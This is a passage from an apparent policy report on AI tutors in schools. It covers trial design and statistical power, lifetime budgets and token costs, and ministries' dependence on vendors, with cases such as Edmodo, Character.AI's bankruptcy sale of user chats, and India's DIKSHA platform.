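The second year is especially valuable for AI because testing wave 2 as well gives a first-year result for whatever model the supplier is selling by then, and wave 1 shows whether gains last once the novelty has gone.

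The comparison ends when wave 3 gets the tutor, so it cannot measure effects that take longer than two years to appear. Waiting schools may also change their behaviour, for example by putting off buying their own computers. The biggest threat to the comparison is pressure from a member of parliament to move a particular school up the list. Drawing the lots in public helps, because everyone can then see if a school gets the tutor ahead of its turn.

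A lottery makes no more children wait than any other order the ministry could pick, though some officials will feel it is a heartless way to treat them. It also gives a remote school a better chance than a queue that favours good connections.

### How many schools a trial needs

Many trials are too small to answer the question that a ministry is asking. J-PAL defines the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as the smallest true effect that has a given chance, usually 80 per cent, of producing a statistically significant result. That chance is the trial's power. Jakiela, in *Clustering*, a lecture for economics students, gives the formula for trials that assign whole classes or schools. In standard deviations, and with the terms rearranged, it is

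MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / (P(1 − P)J) ]

Here J is the number of schools or classes in the lottery, n is the number of pupils tested in each, and P is the share of schools or classes that get the programme. The 1.96 corresponds to significance at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools or classes rather than among pupils within them. If ρ were 1, every pupil in a school would have the same score, and testing a second pupil would add no information.

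The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classes, 24 in each group, and about 34 pupils per class took the final test. Assume that ρ is 0.2 and that nobody tested the pupils beforehand. Then

2.8 × √[ (0.2 + 0.8/34) / (0.25 × 48) ] ≈ 0.38

With 200 units the answer is about 0.19. Quadrupling the number of units halves the detectable effect.

Adjusting for earlier scores lowers both figures, because much of the difference between schools existed before the programme. If earlier scores explain a share R² of the variation, the detectable effect is multiplied by about √(1 − R²).

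| Units | No earlier scores | Earlier scores explain 50% | Earlier scores explain 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A gain of about 0.10 SD would be a respectable result for a national programme. To detect it, a ministry needs about 200 schools in its evaluation with a good baseline test, or about 700 without one.

Testing more pupils in each school helps very little. With 48 units, testing an unlimited number of pupils would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 0.38 to 0.36. With 200 units, it is 0.19 whether 20 or 34 pupils are tested per school.

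Small trials also exaggerate the gains they detect. The range that Google reported for Sierra Leone implies a standard error of roughly 0.12 SD, so only an estimate above about 0.23 SD would be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.10 SD, a trial like that would find a significant effect about one time in seven, and the estimate would then be more than twice the true gain. Conversely, the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel warns that a finding of no effect may only mean that the study was too small. A minister who cancels a programme because a 48-class trial found nothing may therefore be ending one that works.

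The same formula applies to UNICEF's study, whose proposal describes a "pupil-level" analysis. If that means treating 600 children as 600 independent cases, the study will appear able to detect an effect of 0.23 SD. But if the children come from 20 schools, 30 in each, and ρ is again 0.2, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 0.6 SD, and the pupil-level analysis would find a significant effect about 45 per cent of the time for a product that does nothing. Adjusting for the children's first test scores should reduce this problem, and the researchers can largely avoid it by accounting for schools in the analysis.

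### Whether a ministry can afford it

A trial with 200 schools and two rounds of testing requires 400 school visits. If two examiners, their transport and the printed tests cost $250 a visit, the visits would cost $100,000. Writing the tests, marking them and paying an analyst might bring the total to $300,000. These figures are guesses, but even if they are badly wrong, the trial would be a small part of a large programme's budget. The World Bank's loan for digital learning in El Salvador is $501 million. A $300,000 trial would be 0.06 per cent of that, and one costing five times as much would be 0.3 per cent.

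The objection is stronger for a small country, because a trial needs as many schools there as in a large one. Estonia's pilot year cost €4 million, so the same trial would have taken roughly 7 per cent of the budget. Estonia also has only 154 upper secondary schools, too few for the 200-school design. It could randomise classes instead of schools, though pupils might then share the tutor with friends in other classes. It could also run a joint trial with neighbouring countries.

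A ministry can evaluate a rollout more cheaply if the country already has a reliable national exam, because it then needs only a lottery to choose the schools and the exam records. This approach let researchers follow Peru's laptop schools for a decade. The exam may miss gains among pupils far behind the syllabus, as it did in Rajasthan, but a rough estimate from hundreds of schools is still more useful than no estimate.

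Skill may be scarcer than money. A ministry without a statistician can ask the exam board or a university for help, and the impact evaluation organisation 3ie has published a manual with the formulae and rules of thumb (3ie, 2019). The ministry itself has to stick to the lottery order for two years, which is harder.

The trial is worth paying for only if its results could change what the ministry does. If $10 million of the rollout is still unspent when the results arrive, a $300,000 trial pays for itself if there is at least a 3 per cent chance that it will stop the ministry from wasting that money. Officials should therefore write down, before the lottery, which results would lead them to stop the rollout and which would lead them to change the product or the support that schools get.

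## What a rollout costs over its life

Total cost of ownership is everything a programme costs over its life. For laptops or tablets, that means the devices, power, an internet connection, repair, replacement, teacher training, technical support and software licences. CoSN, an American association for school technology staff, also counts the hours that staff spend dealing with faults. Those hours rarely appear in a budget, because the school already pays the salaries. Chuang, Burnett and Robinson (2021) point out in *Cost-Effectiveness and EdTech* that many of the costs continue after the project that introduced the technology has ended.

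Ministries can easily overlook these costs when they start planning with a purchase price. The World Bank's *Laptops for education* describes ministries that once asked for something that would let pupils and teachers do particular things, but later started by saying how much they wanted to pay for a computer. A $100 laptop needs as much training, electricity and support as a $200 one.

### Three to seven times the purchase price

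Curtiss Wyss and Olsen write that a rollout's total cost can be three to seven times its upfront cost, a range they take from a 2024 World Bank report by Rajasekaran and colleagues. Their total includes maintenance, replacement, technical support, subscriptions and training, but they do not say which programmes the range comes from or how many years it covers. The multiple depends heavily on the number of years, because running costs add up while the purchase price stays the same.

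Older estimates are similar. Spaces4Learning's *How Much Does Technology Really Cost?* (2004) reports that the total cost in four American school districts was two and a half to three times the direct cost. The direct cost already included software and dedicated staff, so the total must have been an even larger multiple of the hardware price.

In 2006, a critic of One Laptop per Child made what he or she called a back-of-the-envelope estimate that each XO laptop would cost $972 over five years, according to Linux Today's *It's Raining OLPC Total Costs of Ownership (1 of 4)*. That is nearly ten times the promised $100 and about five times what governments actually paid. By contrast, *OLPC Total Cost of Ownership Deathmatch (2 of 4)* reports that an Inter-American Development Bank project in Haiti had $5.1 million for 13,200 pupils and 500 teachers, or about $370 each. With so few reliable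 figures, "three to seven times" is useful as a warning but too uncertain to use in a ministry's budget.

### What AI adds to the budget

An AI service may cost a ministry little or nothing at first, then more as pupils use it more. The World Bank's *Budgeting for AI in education* (Trucano and Yarrow, 2026) describes three ways of paying for school technology, each with its own financial risk. Ministries that buy devices outright risk owning obsolete ones within a few years. Ministries that subscribe to a platform pay the same fee even if nobody uses it. Generative AI brings a third way, in which vendors charge by use, as electricity companies do, and ministries risk a bill that nobody predicted.

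The meter counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Vendors usually charge one price for the text sent to the model and a higher one for the text it writes, so a single exchange costs

(I × p + O × r) / 1,000,000

where I is the number of tokens sent, O the number written, and p and r the prices per million. In June 2024 OpenAI charged $5 and $15 for its GPT-4o model, according to The Learning Agency's *Navigating the High Costs of AI in EdTech*. Suppose that a pupil's question, the tutor's instructions and the conversation so far come to 1,500 tokens, and the answer to 300. The exchange would then have cost 1.2 cents. Those prices are old, but GDT's *Tokenomics* gives similar costs for the University of Michigan's own AI tool: less than 1 cent for a short question and a paragraph in reply, and 1 to 2 cents for a one-page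 reply.

A company may spend little on a free offer. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month of the country's agreement with OpenAI, which would cost $15,000 at 1 cent each. Training more than 84,000 educators probably cost far more, whoever paid for it.

Even when the model is free, the ministry has to pay for cloud hosting to connect the tutor to its pupil records, people to adapt it to the curriculum, and staff to test and monitor it. Supporting local languages adds to the cost. EdTech Hub's *Measuring Costs and Benefits of AI to Support TVET Learning* (2026) describes a Southeast Asian training centre that considered adding a chatbot to its learning site. Basic translation would have been cheap, but a chatbot that could mix English and a local language in one answer, as many learners do, would have cost more.

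### A budget for a million pupils

Suppose a ministry has a million pupils in 2,500 schools, each with 400 pupils and ten teachers. It is comparing three programmes over five years: a laptop for every pupil, an AI tutor on 25 shared tablets per school, and an AI tutor on phones that pupils already have. With the shared tablets, classes of 40 work in pairs, so one class at a time uses 20 tablets and five are spare.

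The budget rests on these assumptions:

- A laptop or tablet costs $200. From the second year, schools replace 10 per cent of them annually. Repairs cost 5 per cent of the purchase price each year.
- Wiring or solar panels cost $5,000 per school.
- A school's internet connection costs $100 a month. For pupils on phones, the ministry instead pays for $10 of mobile data each per year.
- One assistant per school earns $150 a month, as in the Rajasthan trial of Mindspark. The phone programme has no assistants, because pupils use the tutor at home.
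- Training costs $100 per teacher in the first year and $50 in each later year.
- Learning software for the laptops costs $2 per pupil per year.
- Each pupil has 10 exchanges a week with the AI tutor, for 36 weeks a year, at 1 cent each. In the Sierra Leone trial, the message counts suggest about six per pupil over two lessons.
- Cloud hosting and account management cost $1 million a year.
- Local-language and curriculum work costs $2 million in the first year and $500,000 in each later year.
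- Oversight staff and regular tests of the tutor cost $300,000 a year.

These figures are guesses, apart from the assistants' wage, the laptop price and the price per exchange. A ministry can replace them with its own, or start from a free online calculator that has default prices for Latin America and the Caribbean (Prado de Almeida, Gamberini Coz and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Learning Cost Calculator*).

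| Cost over five years ($ million) | Laptop for every pupil | AI tutor on shared tablets | AI tutor on pupils' phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 200 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Replacement | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Repair | 50 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Power | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Connection | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Assistants | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Training | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Software licences | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI use | 0 | 18 | 18 |
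| Hosting | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Language and curriculum | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Oversight | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **397.5** | **106.6** | **86** |
| Per pupil per year | $80 | $21 | $17 |

The laptop programme costs about $398 per pupil over five years, close to the Haitian figure and twice the purchase price. The shared-tablet programme is far cheaper, though it costs more than eight times the purchase price of its tablets. That multiple is high because the ministry buys few tablets but still has to pay for power, a connection and an assistant in every school. The programme with the lowest multiple is the most expensive, so a ministry can't use the multiple to find the cheapest programme.

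Using pupils' phones saves less than it seems to, because mobile data costs more than the tablets. Chuang and colleagues projected that data would also be the largest cost of a WhatsApp teaching project for refugee children in Lebanon, at 39 per cent of the budget, compared with 27 per cent for teachers' salaries. The programme using pupils' phones leaves out those without one, and nobody makes sure that the others use the tutor. At $17 per pupil, it could produce much less learning than shared tablets at $21.

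The budget for internet connections is probably too low to support the shared tablets. Only 44 per cent of primary schools in Latin America report having internet access, and Prado de Almeida and colleagues note that the connection often reaches only the school office. Extending it to classrooms, at $2,000 per school, would add $5 million.

Starting with teachers costs least. The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education*, which summarises a 2026 working paper on costs, recommends introducing tools for lesson planning, feedback and coaching before tools for pupils, because teachers' tools need fewer devices. If all 25,000 teachers in the example used AI on their own phones, with $50 of data a year and 100 exchanges a week each, the five-year total would be about $29 million, or $6 per pupil per year. Most of that is training, data, hosting and language work. But the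 African trials tested tutors for pupils, so a ministry cannot assume the same gains from a tool that only teachers use. The World Bank describes the evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI in poorer countries as very limited.

It also argues that ministries should compare the cost of AI with the cost of expanding ordinary teaching. Sub-Saharan Africa would need an extra $6.4 billion a year for primary teachers and $38.7 billion for secondary teachers to meet the UN's education goal by 2030. This comparison favours AI, because pupils in the successful trials used the tutor with a teacher in the room, so the ministry would be paying for both. It is fairer to compare the tutor with what else the same money would buy. If a teacher costs $3,000 a year, the $21 million annual cost of the shared-tablet programme would pay for about 7,100 more teachers and cut the average class from 40 pupils to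 31.

### When pupils use the tutor more than planned

The $18 million for AI use depends on the weekly exchanges per pupil and the price per exchange, and the ministry cannot be sure of either. This table shows the five-year bill for a million pupils, in millions of dollars.

| Exchanges per pupil per week | 0.1 cent each | 1 cent each | 3 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 54 |
| 50 | 9 | 90 | 270 |
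| 150 | 27 | 270 | 810 |

A pupil might use 10 exchanges a week in two supervised lessons. A pupil who also uses the tutor for homework every evening could easily reach 50, and at 3 cents an exchange, the tutor would then cost more than all the laptops. If the ministry budgets for 10 exchanges a week and pupils average 30, its money for a 36-week school year will run out after 12 weeks. It then has to find more money, limit each pupil's use or switch the tutor off, possibly just before exams.

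A flat fee per pupil avoids this, but it is often poor value. When the metered price is 1 cent an exchange, a flat fee of $10 a year saves money only if pupils average more than 28 exchanges a week. Most school software gets far less use than planned, as Khan Academy did in Uttar Pradesh, so a metered price with a monthly cap will usually be cheaper. But with a metered price, the ministry saves money whenever pupils stop using the tutor, so officials short of cash would have little reason to find out why use had fallen.

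### Whether falling prices solve the problem

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). If the ministry's price per exchange fell that fast and use stayed the same, the shared-tablet programme's AI bill would be $3.6 million in the first year, under $300,000 in the second and almost nothing after that. The five-year total would be $3.9 million, instead of $18 million at a constant price.

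That would cut the programme's total only from $106.6 million to $92.5 million, or by 13 per cent. Even a free model would leave $88.6 million to pay. Solar panels, school connections and tablets do not get 13 times cheaper in a year, and assistants' wages will probably rise.

Falling AI prices save much more when use is heavy. At 150 exchanges a week and 1 cent each, AI accounts for three-quarters of the shared-tablet programme's cost. If the price fell 13-fold each year, the five-year AI bill would drop from $270 million to under $60 million. But lower prices also encourage more use. If pupils went from 10 exchanges a week to 150 in a year when the price fell 13-fold, the AI bill would still rise by about 15 per cent.

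The Epoch estimate is also for a fixed level of performance, and ministries may move to better models. In June 2024 GPT-4o cost half as much per token as The Learning Agency's figure for its predecessor, but a ministry that switched to it from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for better answers would have paid ten times as much per token. Newer models may also use more tokens, because many work through a problem at length before answering and vendors charge for that text too.

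To save money as AI prices fall, a ministry has to keep moving to cheaper models that perform as well as its present one. For each move, it has to repeat the acceptance test and check again how well the model handles the local language. If the new model comes from another company, the ministry also pays a switching cost. It gets the savings only if its contract lets the price fall. Under a five-year contract fixed at 1 cent an exchange, the vendor would keep them.

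Cheaper models let some ministries afford heavy use of an AI tutor, but they do little for a school without electricity. The small offline models that the World Bank recommends for places with poor connections could remove much of the connection and usage cost, but they would still need devices, power and someone to look after them.

### When donor money ends

Donors often pay to start a programme and leave the government to run it. In the shared-tablet example, the first year costs about $42.5 million because it includes the tablets, the power supply and half of the language work. Each later year costs about $16 million. A donor who pays for the whole first year covers 40 per cent of the five-year cost, and the ministry must then find $16 per pupil every year. That is a very large addition in a country that spends $100 a year on each pupil, most of it on salaries. At the end of the fifth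 year, at least 37,500 of the original tablets would still need replacing, for another $7.5 million.

Curtiss Wyss and Olsen warn that when donors such as USAID, the American aid agency, withdraw, governments may have to move school technology money to more essential things. Even a smaller cut in the Rajasthan programme halved pupils' use of the software. The programme spread each lab assistant, who cost $150 a month, over three or four schools, which saved at most about $1,350 per school per year.

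In Rajasthan, use recovered after the people running the programme noticed it had fallen and stepped in. When a donor leaves, those people may leave too. Funding in Rajasthan was also reduced rather than ended, so the case probably understates what happens when a donor stops paying altogether.

Another possible source of money is universal service funds, which governments typically collect from telecoms companies to extend networks to poor and remote areas. The World Bank suggests using these funds to subsidise cloud computing, but that would leave less money to connect the schools that still have no internet.

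A loan also delays the problem. The World Bank's $501 million for digital learning in El Salvador runs until 2031, after which the government has to repay it and pay to keep the technology running. A ministry can make the increase less sudden by taking over part of the running costs each year while the donor or lender is still funding the programme. A finance ministry that refuses to pay a quarter of the $16 million in the second year is unlikely to pay all of it in the sixth.

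## How a ministry becomes dependent on a vendor

A government that takes over the running costs of a programme also inherits its supplier, and by then leaving may cost more than staying. The switching cost is the money, time and lost data or skills involved in moving from one supplier to another. A government is dependent on a vendor when it cannot bear the cost of changing supplier or going without one. A ministry can be dependent on a product it likes and gets cheaply, and may not notice until the price rises or the product disappears.

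### How the cost of leaving grows

A ministry becomes dependent on a vendor through ordinary use of its platform. Teachers write lessons and quizzes for it, pupils' marks and work collect in their accounts, district staff learn to fix the usual faults, and the ministry buys devices that suit the software. Techpoint Africa's *Who controls AI systems once governments adopt them?* describes the same process in African governments that adopt AI, where an institution gradually organises itself around the system it bought.

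Suppose a ministry with a million pupils signs up to one vendor's platform and buys tablets made to run it. This table gives invented figures for what leaving would cost per pupil.

| Cost of leaving, per pupil | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding lessons and quizzes | $1.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Moving accounts and records | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Retraining teachers | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
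| Replacing tablets early | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total** | **$6.50** | **$8.50** | **$12.00** |

Lessons, records and habits cost more to replace each year because teachers and pupils keep adding to them. The cost of replacing tablets to switch vendors falls over time, since after four years many are nearly due for replacement anyway. If the ministry then buys tablets that run several vendors' software, it removes this cost for good. If it buys the same kind again, the cost goes back to $4.

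A ministry that leaves a platform few teachers use loses little apart from the devices. The programmes that work best therefore create the most dependence, and any successful programme will create some.

### What the vendor can charge

A vendor can charge a dependent customer up to

S / T

more per year than a rival, where S is the switching cost and T is the number of years over which the customer expects to recover it. Suppose that a rival offers the same service for $10 a pupil per year, and that moving would cost the ministry $12 a pupil, which it spreads over four years. The rival's real price is then $10 + $12/4, or $13. The present vendor can charge anything up to $13 without giving the ministry a reason to leave. The extra $3 a pupil comes to $3 million a year for a million pupils.

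The rule is a simplified version of a result in economics. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey models in which a seller sets its price just below a rival's price plus the customer's switching cost. Tuck School of Business' *Lock-in* expresses the limit in present values, meaning that future payments count for less than money today. That makes the limit higher, because the ministry has to pay the switching cost now and recovers it slowly. If money costs the ministry a rate r per year, the most that the vendor can add is

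S × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ)

If money costs the ministry 10 per cent, the $3 limit rises to $3.79. A ministry that can hardly raise cash may behave as though money cost it 30 per cent, and the limit is then $5.54. A minister who expects to be in office for only two more years will want the move to pay off by then, so T falls to 2 and the limit is $6. A vendor can therefore charge the most for the same product to the governments that are shortest of money and change ministers most often.

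A vendor can also exploit a dependent ministry by lowering quality instead of raising the price, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. It might answer support calls more slowly or, with an AI service, switch to a cheaper model under the same name.

It is less certain how far vendors use this power. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of mainframe purchases by American federal agencies in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it. The study does not show what this cost them. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, concedes that there is little convincing evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, though most models and a few laboratory experiments suggest that they do.

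He writes that the pattern of a low price followed by a high one is clearest when sellers negotiate with each customer separately. A company with one public price for everyone cannot raise it for existing customers without putting off new ones. Companies negotiate national AI agreements one at a time and mostly don't publish the prices, so a vendor can offer a new customer a better deal than an existing one gets.

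### Dependence on price

A ministry becomes dependent on a vendor when no rival sells a substitute that works with what the ministry already owns. Several manufacturers could supply Indonesia's Chromebooks, but only Google could license the software for managing them. Once schools have a million of these laptops, competition between manufacturers does not hold down the price of the licence.

Free services create the same dependence. For years Google gave qualifying schools and universities unlimited online storage, but Google (2021) announced that from July 2022 each institution would get 100 terabytes free, shared among all its users. That is more than most schools need, and Google gave well over a year's notice. But Boston University's *University negotiates discount for new Google Workspace charges* reports that the university was already storing 6.5 petabytes, 65 times the free amount.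 Its student government accused Google of price gouging, and the university negotiated a discount.

Boston University had a vice president for information services to negotiate for it. A small ministry would have much less bargaining power. Kazakhstan could be in this weak position if its free ChatGPT licences end.

### Dependence on data

Edmodo, an American learning platform that worked like a social network for school classes, had 100 million users when it announced in August 2022 that it would close the following month. The company would delete every account and its contents. THE Journal's *Edmodo Users* (2022) explains what people on the free version could save. Teachers could export their gradebooks as a spreadsheet and download documents, but they had to open each PDF separately. They could print quizzes one at a time, but they could not download quizzes or assignments in a form that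 another platform could use. Edmodo suggested taking screenshots of posts and messages.

Teachers lost the material that had taken the most work to make, because it existed only in Edmodo's own format. They kept the marks, which were in spreadsheet files that other programs could open.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, accused Edmodo of using children's personal information for advertising without their parents' consent, and of keeping it indefinitely until at least 2020. The order includes a $6 million penalty, which the authorities suspended because Edmodo could not pay. According to the Justice Department's *Permanent injunction imposed*, the court also ordered the company to destroy the data it had improperly collected from children under 13. The FTC also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms built with such data, which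 matters more for AI companies than it did for Edmodo.

### Dependence on skill

People's habits are often the hardest thing to change. *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, by the economist Hal Varian, considers a switch from Windows to Linux. The user may have to change document formats and programs, but the most important burden is the time and effort of learning a new system. When the computer company Sun entered the office software market against Microsoft Office, it gave away its own package, StarOffice.

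A ministry may keep its current vendor even when a rival's product is free, because switching means retraining teachers. If retraining costs $100 per teacher and the ministry spreads that over four years, the current vendor can charge $25 a year per teacher and still cost no more than the free rival. This helps explain why Microsoft's office software gave it an advantage in one Asian country's classrooms, and why companies train teachers for free.

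Skill dependence affects technicians as well. District technicians who have managed Chromebooks for five years know Google's management console. If the ministry buys Windows laptops next time, the district has to run two systems until the last Chromebook wears out.

### Dependence on a vendor's survival or goodwill

Edmodo failed despite its popularity because it earned almost nothing. On EdTech's *The end of the road for Edmodo* reports that its revenue was $1 million in 2017, after investors had put in nearly $100 million. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, bought it in 2018 for $137.5 million. In early 2020, as schools closed for the pandemic, Egypt's education ministry chose Edmodo for more than 22 million pupils and a million teachers.

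NetDragon closed the free version of Edmodo to concentrate on paid national rollouts, according to its *Edmodo announced closure of its B2C version* (2022), which gave Egypt, Thailand and Ghana as examples. On EdTech had first guessed that the Egyptian deal had collapsed. Its *Update on Edmodo* (2022) corrected the guess and criticised the notice of just over five weeks, shortly before the autumn term, as ridiculously short.

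Governments that paid for a platform could expect to keep it, while teachers who had used it free for years lost access. Paying gives a ministry some protection because a company is slower to abandon a source of revenue, but the company can still fail or sell its education business.

A financially sound company can withdraw its service too. Nighat and Patil (2026), in *Is procurement the missing piece of the digital sovereignty puzzle?*, describe GovChat, a South African service through which 13 million people dealt with the government. It ran on WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, threatened to remove it during the pandemic. South Africa's Competition Tribunal temporarily blocked the removal in 2021. A state without a working competition authority would have had to ask Meta to reconsider. Rori, the maths tutor that pupils used in Ghana, also runs on WhatsApp.

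Owning a platform doesn't guarantee its survival. After the pandemic, UNICEF commissioned the research partnership EdTech Hub to map national learning platforms in 184 countries. The study covered 471 platforms that national governments had developed, owned or maintained (EdTech Hub, *Discovering Digital Learning Platforms*, 2023). Of these, 32 per cent no longer existed, had not been updated since 2020 or had broken links (Thinley, *What Should Ministries of Education Prioritise When Crafting Their EdTech Strategies?*, 2024). That is about 150 platforms, many of them barely two years old.

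Some of these closures may have been sensible, because a site built for remote lessons is less needed once schools reopen. Four in five platforms were only libraries of materials, so pupils probably lost little personal work. But many platforms were of doubtful use from the start. UNICEF's *1 in 3 digital learning platforms developed during COVID-19 no longer functional* (2022) reports that only 18 per cent of platforms in low-income countries could run offline, compared with 49 per cent in high-income ones. According to UNICEF's *Strengthening systems*, limited government capacity, missing long-term plans and gaps in financing keep digital education from reaching scale. The same weaknesses would leave a finished platform without anyone to maintain it.

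### What is new with frontier AI

A frontier model gives the vendor more control over the product than any earlier school technology did, because when an AI company retires a model, every customer loses it on the same day. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after many complained. A ministry could face a similar change in the middle of term, after teachers had written lesson plans around the old model's behaviour.

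Access also depends on where the user is. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in countries it does not support, including China, from using its models through its API. An American company must also obey American sanctions and export rules, whatever it has promised a foreign education ministry. These restrictions may never affect an AI tutor used in schools, but the ministry has no say in them and might not be warned before they change.

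When the service ends, no working copy remains. Some of Peru's schools, by contrast, still had XO laptops ten years after the first deliveries.

In other ways, AI makes it easier to leave a vendor. Teachers write prompts in ordinary language, so a lesson prompt written for Gemini will usually work with ChatGPT or Claude after a little adjustment, whereas a teacher who changes learning platforms has to relearn the menus. AI can also do some of the work of converting old quizzes and worksheets. Dependence on skill may therefore be weaker than it was with office software, and competing models are similar enough to limit dependence on price for now.

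Some pupil data is hard to move to a new vendor. If an AI tutor keeps a record of what each pupil has misunderstood, a new vendor's tutor starts without it. A ministry can transfer a list of marks, but one company's estimate of a pupil's level in fractions may mean nothing in another company's system. Pupils' conversations with the tutor are plain text and easy to copy, which makes them easier for the ministry to transfer but also easier to sell.

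### Character.AI and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI, an American company founded in 2021, lets people talk to AI characters. Many of its users were children, although it is not a school product. Its bankruptcy in October 2026 shows what can happen to young people's conversations when an AI company runs out of money.

Character.AI put its platform up for auction, including more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that users had told its "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to those it had flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, as Constantin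 (2026) notes in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

A company formed the day before Character.AI selected it made the opening bid of $10 million. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it set no limits on how the buyer could use the data or pass it on. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, they said the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. At their urging, the court had ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

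The objections seem to have had some effect. On 2 December the company announced that the same bidder had won the platform with an offer of more than $32 million, but would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The court was to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

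That is much better for children than the first proposal, though the exclusion only protects those whose accounts gave their real age. The account of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult would still move to the new owner. The announcement includes a commitment to maintain privacy standards but no specific limits on how the buyer may use adults' chats.

Getting this far took 42 attorneys general, a bankruptcy court and an ombudsman. A foreign education ministry would probably have had to hire a lawyer in Delaware to be heard. The case also shows that a contract offers limited protection, because a bankrupt company has little to lose by breaking it. Edmodo's suspended fine shows the same problem.

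It is safest for the vendor to hold as little pupil data as possible. At the end of each term, a ministry could have the vendor hand over a copy of pupils' records, then delete its own copy or keep only what the tutor needs for the next term. Pupils would lose some continuity, but if the vendor went bankrupt, at most one term's conversations could be sold.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. A government that has downloaded one can keep using that version whatever the developer does later, and can decide where pupils' conversations are sent.

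Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but a school tutor may not need the best model. Pupils in Benin City gained from a chatbot running on GPT-4, and several open-weight models now outperform GPT-4.

The ministry in the earlier budget had a million pupils, each making ten exchanges a week. If all the exchanges fall within 30 school hours and each answer is 300 tokens, the servers must produce about 28,000 tokens a second on average. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and produces 5,000 tokens a second, and the ministry buys double the average capacity to cope with busy hours. It then needs 12 servers, which cost $3.6 million, the same as one year's AI bill at 1 cent an exchange. Buying them looks attractive over five years if that price stays constant. If AI prices keep falling quickly, it doesn't, because the ministry could buy all five years of service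 for about $3.9 million without paying for electricity, repairs or engineers.

Running its own model therefore makes more sense for a ministry as insurance than as a way to save money. Many ministries couldn't manage this, though, because an open-weight model doesn't come with a finished tutor. Somebody has to build and test one that gives hints instead of answers and responds properly to a child in distress, keep the servers secure and be available when they fail.

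It is easier for a ministry to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company than to run one itself. Several companies can host the same model, so a ministry that is unhappy with one can move to another without changing the tutor's behaviour. This makes the ministry less vulnerable to any one company raising its prices or closing, though it still has to trust the host with the data. A ministry that prefers a closed model can keep an open one as a standby and give both the same test questions once or twice a year, with teachers marking the answers. It will then know how much worse the replacement is if the main service disappears.

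### Common formats and several suppliers

Common data formats reduce the cost of moving lessons and records. Standards already exist for class lists, quizzes and whole courses, and a ministry can make them a condition of purchase. Suppose they cut the cost of rebuilding lessons in the table at the start from $5 to $2, and the cost of moving records from $2.50 to $0.50. The switching cost after four years falls from $12 to $7, and the most the vendor can add to its price falls from $3 to $1.75 a pupil per year. For a million pupils, this could save up to $1.25 million a year, and the requirement costs little to write.

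Vendors have reason to resist compatibility because incompatibility is profitable. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that companies probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favour public policy that encourages compatibility. A compatible file format helps only if the data exports correctly, so the ministry still has to test the export early. Teachers will also need retraining when the ministry changes products, whatever the file format.

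Using several suppliers keeps an alternative available, and some governments already do it. Iceland, for example, gave its teachers a choice between Gemini and Claude. But each supplier adds a contract to manage, an acceptance test and a set of training sessions. A ministry with three officials for all its school technology could easily manage two suppliers worse than one. It could instead have one supplier serve most schools and another serve a single district, which would keep some staff familiar with the alternative.

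AI tutors from two different suppliers may also run on the same company's servers, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over 70 per cent of the global cloud market, according to Nighat and Patil. They suggest that countries coordinate their purchasing, and mention a proposal for India, Brazil and southern African states to develop shared procurement guidance. Small states would gain most from buying together because they are worth more to a vendor as a group, but they would first have to agree on what to buy.

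### State-built platforms and DIKSHA

In 2017 India's education ministry launched DIKSHA, a national platform with lessons for pupils and courses for teachers. It runs on Sunbird, open-source software from an Indian nonprofit, the EkStep Foundation. Because the software is open source, no vendor can close it or raise its licence fee, and the government can change the company that hosts the platform. In 2023 the ministry chose Oracle, an American company, to host DIKSHA on its cloud.

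Public ownership did not keep DIKSHA's data safe. Human Rights Watch found in a review of pandemic software that the app could collect pupils' precise location. In January 2023 *Wired* reported that an unprotected cloud server had exposed the names, phone numbers and email addresses of more than a million teachers for over a year. The server had also exposed information about nearly 600,000 pupils, including their names and schools, though their contact details were partly hidden.

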